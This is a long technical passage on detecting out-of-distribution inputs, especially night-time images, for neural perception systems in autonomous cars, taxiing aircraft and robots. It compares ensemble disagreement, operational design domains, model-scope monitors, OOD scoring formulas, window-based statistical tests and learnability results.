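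Ensemble disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar input only if the members react differently to it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that disagreement does not compare an input with the training inputs, so developers have to test whether it picks up unfamiliar ones. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) describes a case where it did not. Three networks that shared a fixed image-processing stage predicted what a robot would see as it pushed a block. When the simulated floor became slippery, the error in the predicted block position grew to 2.79 times its normal size, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. The networks made little use of how the block had moved between frames, so none of them detected the change.

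Unlike nightfall, a slippery floor changes the correct answer more than it changes the image. When the researchers changed the lighting, disagreement did rise, but only to 1.13 times its normal level, which is weak evidence in favour of using ensembles at night. Comparing each prediction with the next real frame worked much better on the slippery floor, where the gap between the two roughly doubled.

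Networks can also agree when a warning is most needed. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five object detectors, all trained on the same photographs, in a simulated car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles an hour. It was a rainy night, and a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. The car needed about 25.6 metres to stop. At that distance, the detectors' average confidence that there was a stop sign was close to zero, so they agreed on the wrong answer. They disagreed strongly only once the car was too close for a normal stop.

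The detectors also missed the sign at that distance in clear daylight with the ambulance in place, so darkness was not the main cause here. In another clear-weather test, Vassilev and colleagues altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture. As the car drove from about 35 to 32 metres away, average confidence fell from 0.65 to 0.15, and the detectors disagreed less while their answers got worse.

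Disagreement between ensemble members is also a poor guide to danger when it is measured on the wrong quantity. Xiong and colleagues trained five-member ensembles for two path-planning systems and measured the spread of the planned end points. This spread predicted which paths came too close to another road user with an AUROC of only 0.60 for one system and 0.63 for the other. The number of members whose plans conflicted with their own traffic forecasts was a better predictor, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.70. The members of each ensemble shared the stages that interpret the camera images, so an error in those stages would have reached all five.

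### A different sensor

Darkness is likely to cause shared errors among cameras and the networks that use them. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) reports that a switch from day to night reduced the performance of vision-based driving systems by about 31 per cent on average. A second network trained on the same daytime pictures can share the first one's errors for two reasons. It may have learned the same misleading clue, such as treating any long bright edge as paint. It also receives the same image, so if underexposure has erased a pedestrian, neither network can find her. Training the second network on night pictures would help with the misleading clue but not with the erased pedestrian.

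A lidar measures the distance to surrounding surfaces by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Radar does much the same with radio waves, and a thermal camera records the heat that objects give off. None of them needs visible light to register a pedestrian, so darkness alone does not make them miss her when the camera does. The lidar is therefore less likely to repeat the camera's mistake, and its agreement counts for more in the odds above, even if it is the less accurate of the two.

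Different sensors can still fail together. Vassilev and colleagues note that water droplets interfere with lidar in heavy rain. Heavy rain also blurs a camera's view, so both sensors may fail on a wet night. An error in the recorded positions of the sensors on the vehicle would distort every comparison between them. The network that interprets the second sensor can also receive inputs unlike its training data. Thermal images change at night because roads and parked cars warmed by the sun cool after dark, so a network trained only on daytime thermal images faces a covariate shift too.

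The sensors must also measure the same thing and produce separate answers. A lidar can confirm that an object stands in the road, but not that a traffic light is red. If a single network merges the camera and lidar data and returns one answer, there is no second answer to compare it with. The comparison must also be precise enough to reveal the errors that matter. For the taxiing aircraft, a satellite receiver accurate to three metres could reveal a ten-metre error in the camera estimate, but not a one-metre error.

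## What makes a night image out of distribution

Confidence and agreement are both computed from a network's outputs. A detector that examines the image instead needs a standard for which images are unfamiliar, and "night" is a vague one. An image can differ from the training data, fall outside the conditions that the designers permit, or be one that this particular network gets wrong. An image can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

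### Three boundaries

The training distribution depends on how the developers collected their data. For the taxiing aircraft, it consists of recordings made on clear mornings, and it would change if the developers added night recordings.

Designers choose a system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which they intend it to work. Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) divides a car's ODD into scenery (such as road types and tunnels), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and moving things (such as traffic). The specification also requires the driving system to monitor these conditions as it drives. An international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), grew out of this specification. BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025) explains how to apply that standard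 and has replaced the 2020 specification.

Regulators are adopting the idea too. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of a draft by the law firm Sidley, lists weather and lighting among the conditions that manufacturers must describe. A related regulation on approving such vehicles will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of the United Nations' notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

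Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the model scope, meaning what a particular network $f$ gets right, as

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$. For a position estimate, "equal" has to mean "within the tolerance". If engineers retrain the same design from different starting weights, the model scope will probably change, while the training distribution and the ODD stay the same. Nobody can map the whole model scope, because that would take the correct answer for every possible image.

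Ideally, designers choose an ODD, collect data that matches it, and train a network that is right throughout it. Dario and colleagues found a large mismatch between the data and the ODD. They limited the ODD of their runway detector to clear daylight and to a standard cone of approach positions and angles. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 images in a published training set were inside the cone, and the team removed the rest before training.

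The aircraft that taxis at night may have the opposite problem, an ODD wider than its training data. If the designers excluded night from the ODD, a clock is enough to keep the aircraft parked after sunset. If they specified dry runways but didn't consider lighting, a dry runway at night satisfies every rule in the ODD, and only a comparison with the training data can reveal the gap. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats "in-ODD" and "in-distribution" as separate properties to assure.

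### Five hard cases

Suppose that a car's network learned from daytime streets and that its ODD is simply "daytime".

| Image | In the training data? | In the ODD? | Does the network read it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floodlit street at midnight | No | No by the clock, unclear by a light meter | Quite possibly |
| Dark tunnel at noon | Perhaps a few frames | Yes by the clock | Doubtful |
| Street at dusk | Perhaps the brighter end of dusk | Depends on the cut-off | Depends on the task |
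| Night street, network pretrained on web pictures | Only in the pretraining pictures | No | More likely than without pretraining |
| Ordinary daytime street that the network misreads | Yes | Yes | No |

Khastgir defines daytime as more than 2,000 lux of ambient light and night as less than 1 lux, with "low-ambient" light in between. A street lamp might put 20 lux on the road, so a lit street at midnight is night by the clock but could count as low-ambient by a light meter. In the tunnel, it is day by the clock and the sun's height, but the camera receives a dark image. The specification lists tunnels and artificial light separately, so designers can permit or forbid each, but the one-word ODD doesn't specify whether either is allowed. The cars that collected the daytime data may have driven through a tunnel, which would put a few dark images in the training distribution, though probably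 too few for the network to learn much from.

Day turns to night gradually, and darker images are not always harder for a network. *LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) tested a lane detector trained on daytime recordings, which scored 0.63 on other daytime recordings, 0.61 at night and 0.56 at dawn or dusk. The score is F1, which combines the share of reported lanes that are real with the share of real lanes that the detector reports. Dusk may have been worse than night because low sun can cause glare, while lane paint reflects headlights well. The recordings come from different drives, so the routes may also explain some of the differences. Still, this detector's score fell only slightly at night, whereas the street-labelling networks that Sakaridis and colleagues tested in Zurich did badly after dark. Another copy of the lane detector, trained on residential streets, fell from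 0.60 there to 0.41 on other urban roads, although most people would barely notice the change in surroundings.

When a network is pretrained, it is unclear which training data should count in deciding whether a night image is out of distribution. Developers often start with a network trained on a large general collection of images and then tune it on their own, as Dario and colleagues did with 6,410 images for their runway detector. If the general collection includes streets after dark, the network's features may work reasonably well at night. But the network learned its task only from the tuning images, which all show daylight. Pretraining makes a correct answer at night more likely, but it doesn't show how often the network will be correct.

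The misread daytime image is the most worrying of the five, because neither an ODD check nor a perfect comparison with the training data would raise an alarm. Such images are not rare. Dario and colleagues' detector made an error on about 20 per cent of the uncorrupted test images, by a strict standard for how closely it had to outline the runway. Guérin and colleagues found that one of their classifiers misread 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on, which are as close to the training data as an image can be.

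### What a perfect detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues argue from cases like these that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to detect, partly because nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They brightened small photographs step by step. At one level the classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13 per cent but was still above 80 per cent, and they ask whether those images should count as out of distribution. Their example uses extra light, but dusk raises the same difficulty. A geometric boundary doesn't solve the problem, because with data as complex as images, even ordinary test images almost never lie in the convex hull of the training images (the smallest region without dents that contains them all). Strictly, only the training images are certain to be in distribution.

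One could instead call a set of images out of distribution when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Guérin and colleagues consider this definition clear, but it depends on the network and applies to a whole set, so it can't be used to classify a single image from the camera.

Their main experiment sets the ambiguity aside. They took three collections of small images and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three with new classes, three with covariate shifts (brightening, blur and coarse pixels) and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to cause errors. This gave 27 OOD datasets and, with two network designs, 54 test scenarios.

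They knew which set each image came from, so in each scenario they could simulate a perfect OOD detector without a new method. The detector rejected every image from the unfamiliar set and accepted every image from the ordinary test set. They then measured its recall (the share of the network's errors it caught) and its precision (the share of rejected images the network had misread).

With new classes, every rejection by the perfect detector was justified. But its median recall over the 18 experiments was below 0.93, so it typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images. Under covariate shift and adversarial attack, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

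An invented example shows where these results come from. Suppose a network misreads 500 of 10,000 ordinary images, and all of another 10,000 that show new classes. The perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95 per cent. Now replace the new classes with 10,000 blurred images, of which the network misreads 2,000. The detector catches 2,000 of the 2,500 errors, or 80 per cent, and 8,000 of its 10,000 rejections are needless. Its recall is lower because the network misreads only a fifth of the blurred images, so the ordinary errors make up a larger share of the total. Recall falls further, to 31 per cent, if only one image in ten is blurred, as might happen on a real road.

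Real detectors match the model scope less closely than this ideal one does. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that common detectors measure whether an image produces unusual features inside the network, or whether the network is unsure of the label. Neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector using the classifier's features separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the training had not required the classifier to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

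Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors over the 54 scenarios, two using the network's internal features and four using its final scores. The ranking depended on the goal. One monitor clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. An engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

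One proposal is to judge monitors by the network errors they catch, a task called out-of-model-scope detection. Researchers could keep the same monitors and labelled datasets and change only how they score the results. The proposal also suggests a small change to monitors that learn what "normal" looks like from the training images: developers should first discard the images that the network misclassifies. For one simple monitor, this raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision unchanged at 0.68.

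### Errors that nobody has sampled

The proposal needs labelled images from the conditions in question. If the developers never sampled a condition, they have no errors to count, and an image's unfamiliarity may be the only warning available.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) give this reply a mathematical basis in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume we know the entire labelled training distribution and the entire distribution of new images, but none of the new labels. They prove that, without further assumptions, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images if and only if this information determines their correct labels, $p(y \mid x)$. Estimating the accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

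Covariate shift looks like the easy case, because it leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged. The error rate at night would then be an average over daytime examples, each multiplied by how much more common it is at night:

$$\text{error}_{\text{night}} = E_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{day}}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{night}}(x)}{p_{\text{day}}(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right]$$

The last factor is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right. The formula works only if every image that occurs at night can also occur by day. For a runway after dark, $p_{\text{day}}(x)$ is zero, and the weights fail just as they did for retraining. The 40,000 morning images do not establish whether a certain pattern of dark pixels means two metres left of the centre line or on it. Two rules for reading dark images could both fit all the morning data, with the network right under one and wrong under the other.

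This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to replace OOD detection altogether, but it has less force for night than for conditions that nobody foresaw, because engineers can record and label night images in advance, as Sakaridis and colleagues did, and then count errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. The two positions also overlap. Guérin and colleagues want unfamiliar images in the tests and accept detectors built for OOD detection, and they object mainly to how researchers score those detectors.

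Garg and colleagues' own method fills some of the gap by assuming that confidence falls roughly in line with accuracy. It sets a confidence threshold on familiar images so that the share of images above it equals the known accuracy. If a network is right on 90 per cent of daytime images and its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 90 per cent of them, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence then exceeds 0.7 on only 60 per cent of unlabelled night images, the method estimates 60 per cent accuracy at night. On a wide range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It fails when a network's confidence stays high on inputs it gets wrong, and Garg and colleagues stress that every such method must fail under some kinds of shift.

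Wu and colleagues tried several of these methods on lane detection, and this one did worse than averaging the detector's confidence. They suggest that methods tuned on familiar data overfit to it. Their own method, LanePerf, trains another network to predict the F1 score from features of the image and the detected lanes. It had the lowest average error across all the changes of scene, weather and time of day, at 0.117, compared with 0.130 for average confidence. At night, average confidence did slightly better, with an error of 0.098 compared with LanePerf's 0.113.

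An error of about 0.1 is five times the actual drop in the detector's performance from day to night, so neither method could have reliably shown from one recording whether darkness had worsened the detector's performance. Both were better at ranking the night recordings from easiest to hardest, which would help developers decide which ones to label first. But each estimate covers about 200 consecutive frames, or 20 seconds at ten images a second, which is too slow for an alarm that has to stop a car.

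### Predicting failure directly

A monitor can also learn from examples of failure. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained such a monitor for an object detector that looks for people. They labelled each training image "unsafe" if the detector had missed anyone and "safe" otherwise. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those that DINO, a general-purpose network pretrained on unlabelled pictures, produces for the same image. It learns to make the two match on safe images and differ on unsafe ones. The researchers used ordinary images to set its threshold so that it would wrongly reject 5 per cent of the safe ones.

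Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in ordinary test images. It found 84.5 per cent in the images that the monitor accepted, but only 65.1 to 65.5 per cent with three standard OOD methods. Most of these failures were on familiar kinds of image, which supports Guérin and colleagues.

The new monitor's advantage shrank when the images changed. In rain, snow and fog, it raised the share of people found from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent, while the OOD methods reached between 67.3 and 68.3 per cent. On line drawings, two of the OOD methods did better than the new monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test night separately. They warn that the monitor could be weaker on scenes far beyond DINO's own training data, so a pretrained network used as a check may itself face out-of-distribution images.

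Dario and colleagues compared monitors for all three boundaries on the runway detector. Their ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles, their OOD monitor compared simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images, and their model-scope monitor examined the detector's internal features. On uncorrupted test images, the OOD and model-scope monitors caught almost the same number of errors, each about a fifth of the total. But the OOD monitor needlessly rejected 15.0 per cent of all images, compared with 6.6 per cent for the model-scope monitor.

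The order reversed on deliberately corrupted images, though none of the corruptions simulated night. Under the heaviest noise, the detector misread 82 per cent of the images. The OOD monitor caught all these errors by rejecting every image, while the model-scope monitor, whose signals come from the network that the noise had disrupted, caught only about 6 per cent. In the thickest fog, the detector was still right on 71 per cent of the images, and the OOD monitor caught nearly all the errors but also rejected 94 per cent of the correct answers. Under medium blur, like the view through frosted glass, both monitors missed more than four fifths of the errors.

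Dario and colleagues recommend running the monitors in sequence, with the ODD and OOD checks before the network and the model-scope check after it. On the uncorrupted images, all three together caught about half of the errors but also rejected 31 per cent of all images needlessly. Dario and colleagues consider that rejection rate too high for a safety-critical system.

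## How detectors score an unfamiliar image

Each formula for an OOD score assumes something about how unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones. We can test these assumptions on the wet grass from the earlier example, where a classifier trained on clear mornings labels a lamplit patch beside a dark runway "paint" with 99.3 per cent confidence. The figures for the patch are invented. In every formula below, a higher score should mean a less familiar image.

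### Scores from the network's output

The simplest score comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the network's confidence:

$$S(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

This assumes that a network is less confident in its answer when an image is unfamiliar. The assumption fails for the wet grass, which scores 0.007, the same as a daytime patch of real paint with the same confidence. Sun and Lampert (2018) report a more extreme case in *KS(conf)*, where they gave a well-known classifier a completely black image and it returned the label "web site".

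The energy score uses the raw scores $z_k$ before softmax turns them into percentages:

$$S(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Suppose the network gives real paint by day raw scores of 9 for paint and 4 for grass, and gives the wet grass at night 6 and 1. The gap is 5 in both cases, so the confidence is the same. The energy score is about −9 for the real paint and −6 for the wet grass, so a detector can use it to distinguish them.

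The energy score relies on familiar images producing higher raw scores overall. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, because its loss depends only on the gaps between raw scores. An input scaled far beyond the training data may even have raw scores of 15 and 5, which would make it look more familiar than real paint.

### Scores from the network's features

Other detectors use the features $h(x)$ that the network computes just before its raw scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features lie from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

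$$S(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains how much each feature normally varies within a class and how the features vary together. Dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little.

In an example with two unrelated features, edge length and graininess, daytime paint patches have an average edge length of 2.0 (standard deviation 0.5) and an average graininess of 0.5 (standard deviation 0.1). The wet grass has an edge length of 2.5 and, because of sensor noise in the dark, a graininess of 0.9. These values are one and four standard deviations above the paint averages, so if paint is the nearest class, the grass scores $1^2 + 4^2 = 17$. Ordinary paint patches score 2 on average.

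The method assumes that each class forms one oval cloud of features and that unfamiliar images fall outside all the clouds. It also works only if the network has kept the feature that sets the unfamiliar image apart. Graininess may not help to tell paint from grass by day, so the network may have discarded it in training. If only edge length is left, the wet grass scores 1, which is the average for real paint.

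A nearest-neighbour score drops the assumption about oval clouds. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$S(x) = \lVert h(x) - h(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

The choice of $k$ matters when the training set contains a few odd images. If a car's daytime recordings include three frames from a dark tunnel, a night image's features may be close to those of the three frames. The detector would then treat the night image as familiar with $k = 1$, but probably not with $k = 50$. The detector has to store and search a large set of features while the car is driving, and it works only if unfamiliar images have features far from those of the training images.

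### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image with an encoder $E$ and rebuilds it with a decoder $D$. After training on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly:

$$S(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, calls scoring images by an autoencoder's reconstruction error a common approach and mentions its use in a collision-avoidance system. This score can be unreliable in the dark. A nearly black image contains little detail to reconstruct, so an autoencoder that returns another nearly black image has an error close to zero, even if the scene is unfamiliar.

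The idea of estimating a network's reliability on each image is older than most of the methods here. ALVINN, a small network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s, received a road image of 30 by 32 pixels and had 30 output units, each standing for a steering direction. It was trained to produce a smooth hump of activity around the correct direction. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, first estimated the network's reliability from the shape of that hump. The more misshapen the hump, the larger the steering error tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.82. But when a large part of the right-hand lane marking was missing from the image, the hump was slightly more regular than on a normal road.

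Because the output could look normal on a strange road, Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, also trained the network to rebuild its input. The score was $1 - \rho(I, R)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the pixels of the image $I$ and those of the reconstruction $R$:

$$\rho(I,R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar I\,\bar R}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}$$

The bars are averages over the pixels and the $\sigma$s are standard deviations. On a quarter-mile drive from a one-lane road onto a two-lane road, this score had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error. The van used the score to set its speed, driving faster when the reconstruction was good, and to choose between networks trained on different kinds of road.

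That result comes from one short drive on a road of unfamiliar width. The score would be less suited to detecting darkness, because Pomerleau chose correlation so that overall brightness and contrast would not affect it. A familiar image dimmed to a tenth of its brightness still correlates just as well with the same reconstruction. Uniform dimming might therefore not raise the score, though lamps, glare and noise could.

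Pomerleau switched to a scanning laser for driving at night. A network trained on the laser's images by day later drove the van at 6 miles an hour in total darkness. The laser supplies its own light, so nightfall barely changed the network's input.

### Estimating how common an image is

Density models seem to address the problem most directly. They learn the distribution $p(x)$ of the training images, and the score is high where the density is low:

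$$S(x) = -\log p(x)$$

Li and colleagues point out that the probability that an image is unfamiliar depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and that a model of the training images gives only the denominator. Detectors that use only this density assume that it is low for unfamiliar images.

A more accurate density model can be a worse detector, as an example with single numbers in place of images shows. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar numbers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives higher scores to numbers farther from 0 in either direction, and separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives higher scores to larger numbers and reaches an AUROC of 0.921, the best possible for these two groups.

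Li and colleagues found the same with real image features. As they made a density model fit the familiar features less well, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

### A light sensor or a clock

A light sensor can detect darkness directly, without any of these formulas. An alarm set to sound below 2,000 lux, Khastgir's lower limit for daytime, would go off at dusk and in a dark tunnel. A clock with a table of sunset times is even cheaper, but it would miss the tunnel. Both devices are easy to test, and neither depends on what a network has learned.

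Clocks and light sensors work only because the designers anticipated darkness. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), lists other causes of covariate shift, including blurred camera images, vibration from a worn sensor mounting, and more rain or fog than the designers expected. A clock would detect none of these at noon, and a light sensor would detect them only if they also darkened the scene.

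A learned score is therefore worth using mainly for conditions that nobody listed. A light sensor could detect nightfall for the taxiing aircraft, so it would be odd to rely on a learned score for that. Darkness is still a useful test of learned scores, because a detector that misses such an obvious change is unlikely to be reliable on subtler ones.

### One frame or a run of frames

Night lasts for hours, so a detector can use many images to recognise it. Suppose 20 per cent of daytime frames and 45 per cent of night frames have a confidence below 0.6. Flagging every frame below 0.6 would give false alarms on 20 per cent of daytime frames and miss 55 per cent of night frames. Over several hundred frames, though, the difference between 20 and 45 per cent would be clear.

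Sun and Lampert, in a later and longer version of *KS(conf)*, turn this into a test. They first record the network's confidences in familiar conditions. During use, they collect the confidences from $m$ images and compare the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \sup_z \bigl|F_m(z) - F_{\text{ref}}(z)\bigr|$$

Here $F(z)$ is the share of confidences that are at or below $z$, so $D$ is the largest gap between the recent shares and the reference shares. The alarm sounds when $D$ exceeds roughly

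$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate that the engineers will accept. For $\alpha$ of 1 per cent, the exact threshold is 0.161 with 100 images and 0.093 with 300. The gap of 0.25 in the example exceeds both. With 100 independent frames, the test would miss such a night at most about 4 per cent of the time, and with 300 practically never. More frames reduce misses without adding false alarms, whereas moving the threshold for a single image only exchanges one for the other.

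The test compares whole distributions, so it also detects a rise in confidence, which an alarm based on low average confidence would miss. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) similarly warns that scoring each image in a window separately often misses changes in the window as a whole.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) still uses the method, applying it to a sliding window of recent scores and keeping the reference fixed. A fixed reference matters at dusk because the light might fade too slowly to cause an alarm if the detector compared each minute with the minutes just before it.

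Video is a problem for the test because the threshold assumes independent images, and successive frames are nearly identical. Sun and Lampert imitated a frozen camera by running the test on copies of one image. It reliably raised the alarm with as few as 30 copies, even when the image was familiar. This happens because $D$ is always at least 0.5 for identical copies, which is above the threshold of 0.290 for 30 images.

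This is useful if the camera has frozen. But a car waiting at a red light at noon also produces 30 almost identical frames in three seconds. Taking one frame every five seconds would make the frames less alike, but then 100 frames take more than eight minutes. Sun and Lampert designed the test to alert a human operator, and suggest running it perhaps once an hour where time is not critical. An hourly test is frequent enough to detect nightfall, but too slow for a car that has just entered a tunnel.

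### Detection in the dark

Sun and Lampert darkened 100,000 photographs by fixed factors and used them to test five classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table shows results for ResNet50, a standard design, and NASNetAlarge, the most accurate of the five. Sun and Lampert estimated how far apart the confidences on normal and darkened images were, which limits how well any alarm based on a single image's confidence can work. The miss rates follow from that limit for an alarm that sounds on 5 per cent of normal images. The last column gives the number of images with which their test caught the darkening in all 10,000 trials, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

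| Network | Brightness kept | AUROC, one image | Lowest possible miss rate, one image | Images needed for no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1/2 | 0.55 | 88% | 3,000 |
| ResNet50 | 1/5 | 0.69 | 70% | 300 |
| ResNet50 | 1/10 | 0.83 | 48% | 50 |
| ResNet50 | 1/50 | 0.99 | 4% | 10 |
| NASNetAlarge | 1/2 | 0.50 | 93% | more than 10,000 |
| NASNetAlarge | 1/5 | 0.52 | 91% | 10,000 |
| NASNetAlarge | 1/10 | 0.57 | 85% | 3,000 |
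| NASNetAlarge | 1/50 | 0.90 | 33% | 30 |

A network's confidence on a single image is a poor indicator of darkness until the image is almost black. At a tenth of normal brightness, detecting the change takes 50 images with ResNet50 and 3,000 with NASNetAlarge. Sun and Lampert caution that steady confidence does not prove that the labels are still right. NASNetAlarge was more confident about images of random black and white pixels than about ordinary photographs, and labelled them all "window screen".

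Reconstruction error did better than confidence on Mao and colleagues' small indoor car, telling dark frames from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.899, against 0.534 for confidence. These figures do not determine a miss rate, but assuming that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width gives a rough estimate. With false alarms on 5 per cent of normal frames, reconstruction error would miss about 44 per cent of dark frames and confidence about 94 per cent, so even reconstruction error would be unreliable on a single frame.

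Both experiments used artificially darkened images. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) also made its "darkness" category by dimming simulated daytime driving scenes. A real night also has headlights, glare and sensor noise, which could make it easier to detect, but a camera that lengthens its exposure in the dark would make up for some of the lost light. The figures above are therefore only a rough guide to detection on a lit street after sunset.

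*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses real night images from the BDD100K driving dataset, but its statistical test compares whole sets of night and day images. The test can help developers check a dataset, but it does not give a miss rate for a single frame in a moving car.

Newer detectors do very well on some other changes that affect the whole image. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) used the Cityscapes street images as the familiar set and tested detectors on Indian roads. A nearest-neighbour score and a Gaussian mixture, a density model that combines several bell curves, both reached an AUROC of 0.998. Two methods that average a score over all the pixels reached only 0.702 and 0.095. The last figure is far below chance, so that method usually rated the Indian roads as more familiar than the Cityscapes streets.

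The Gaussian mixtures in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reached 0.98 to 0.99 in fog with features from CLIP, a large general-purpose network. These results make it plausible that similar detectors would recognise night, but darkness changes an image differently from fog or foreign roads.

### Objections that also apply at night

Li and colleagues doubt that better formulas can fix scores taken from a classifier. Their detector based on the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.537 on dogs because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'.

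To find out how much of this failure any formula could fix, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features that ImageNet networks produce for both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. With the largest network they tried, pretrained on a huge collection of web images, its AUROC was still below 0.95. The oracle only approximates the best possible detector, since a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.

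Unhelpful features caused another part of the error. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in the feature space, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others.

Many familiar photographs contain several objects, so a network's confidence in any one label is rightly low. Confidence scores separated such photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. When Li and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, scores based on the network's output also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks. Some of the reasons for these results also apply at night, although the figures do not measure night-time detection.

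The objection to using confidence to detect unfamiliar images applies fully to night-time images, as the wet grass shows. Darkness strengthens the objection because engineers try to build networks whose answers do not change with lighting, noise or position. The better they succeed, the less the output will reveal a change in lighting. NASNetAlarge's steady confidence fits this pattern.

Features can also overlap in night images, but there the overlap doesn't always mean an error. A dog with the features of a cat always gets a wrong label, whereas the network may read a night image with ordinary daytime features correctly, in which case the detector should not flag it. The image may also show wet grass with the features of paint, which the network misreads. The distance score is low in both cases.

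Choosing useful features is much easier for night images, because engineers can photograph the runway after dark and see which features change. They could also train a separate classifier to distinguish day from night. Li and colleagues consider an extra "anything else" class unrealistic for most uses because unfamiliar objects have too little in common, but night images do have something in common.

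One shortcut is to train the main network itself to give low confidence on unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues did this, detection of new classes mostly improved, but accuracy on images with covariate shifts fell by more than 10 per cent. A runway network trained this way might become less accurate on dusk images that it could otherwise have handled.

### A proof that no detector works everywhere

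Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a proof that they first published in 2022. They consider an algorithm $A$ that receives $n$ labelled familiar images, the sample $S$, and no unfamiliar ones. It must produce a classifier that labels familiar images correctly and marks all others "unknown". Detection is learnable if the classifier's average error gets as close as we like to the best achievable error as $n$ grows:

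$$E_S\Bigl[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\Bigr] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0$$

$R_D$ is the expected loss on a mixture $D$ of familiar and unfamiliar images, and $h$ ranges over all the classifiers the algorithm could choose. The condition is demanding because one algorithm must satisfy it for every mixture in a chosen collection, at the same rate $\varepsilon(n)$.

No algorithm can always choose the best classifier when familiar and unfamiliar images can look the same and be mixed in any proportion. Suppose the training set contains some dark tunnels that look exactly like certain unfamiliar images. The best classifier accepts these dark images if unfamiliar images are rare in use, but rejects them if unfamiliar images are common. The training data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't use them to tell which classifier is best.

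Ruling out overlap only partly solves the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that, for ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Roughly, with finitely many inputs, the algorithm could wait until it had seen every familiar one and then reject everything else.

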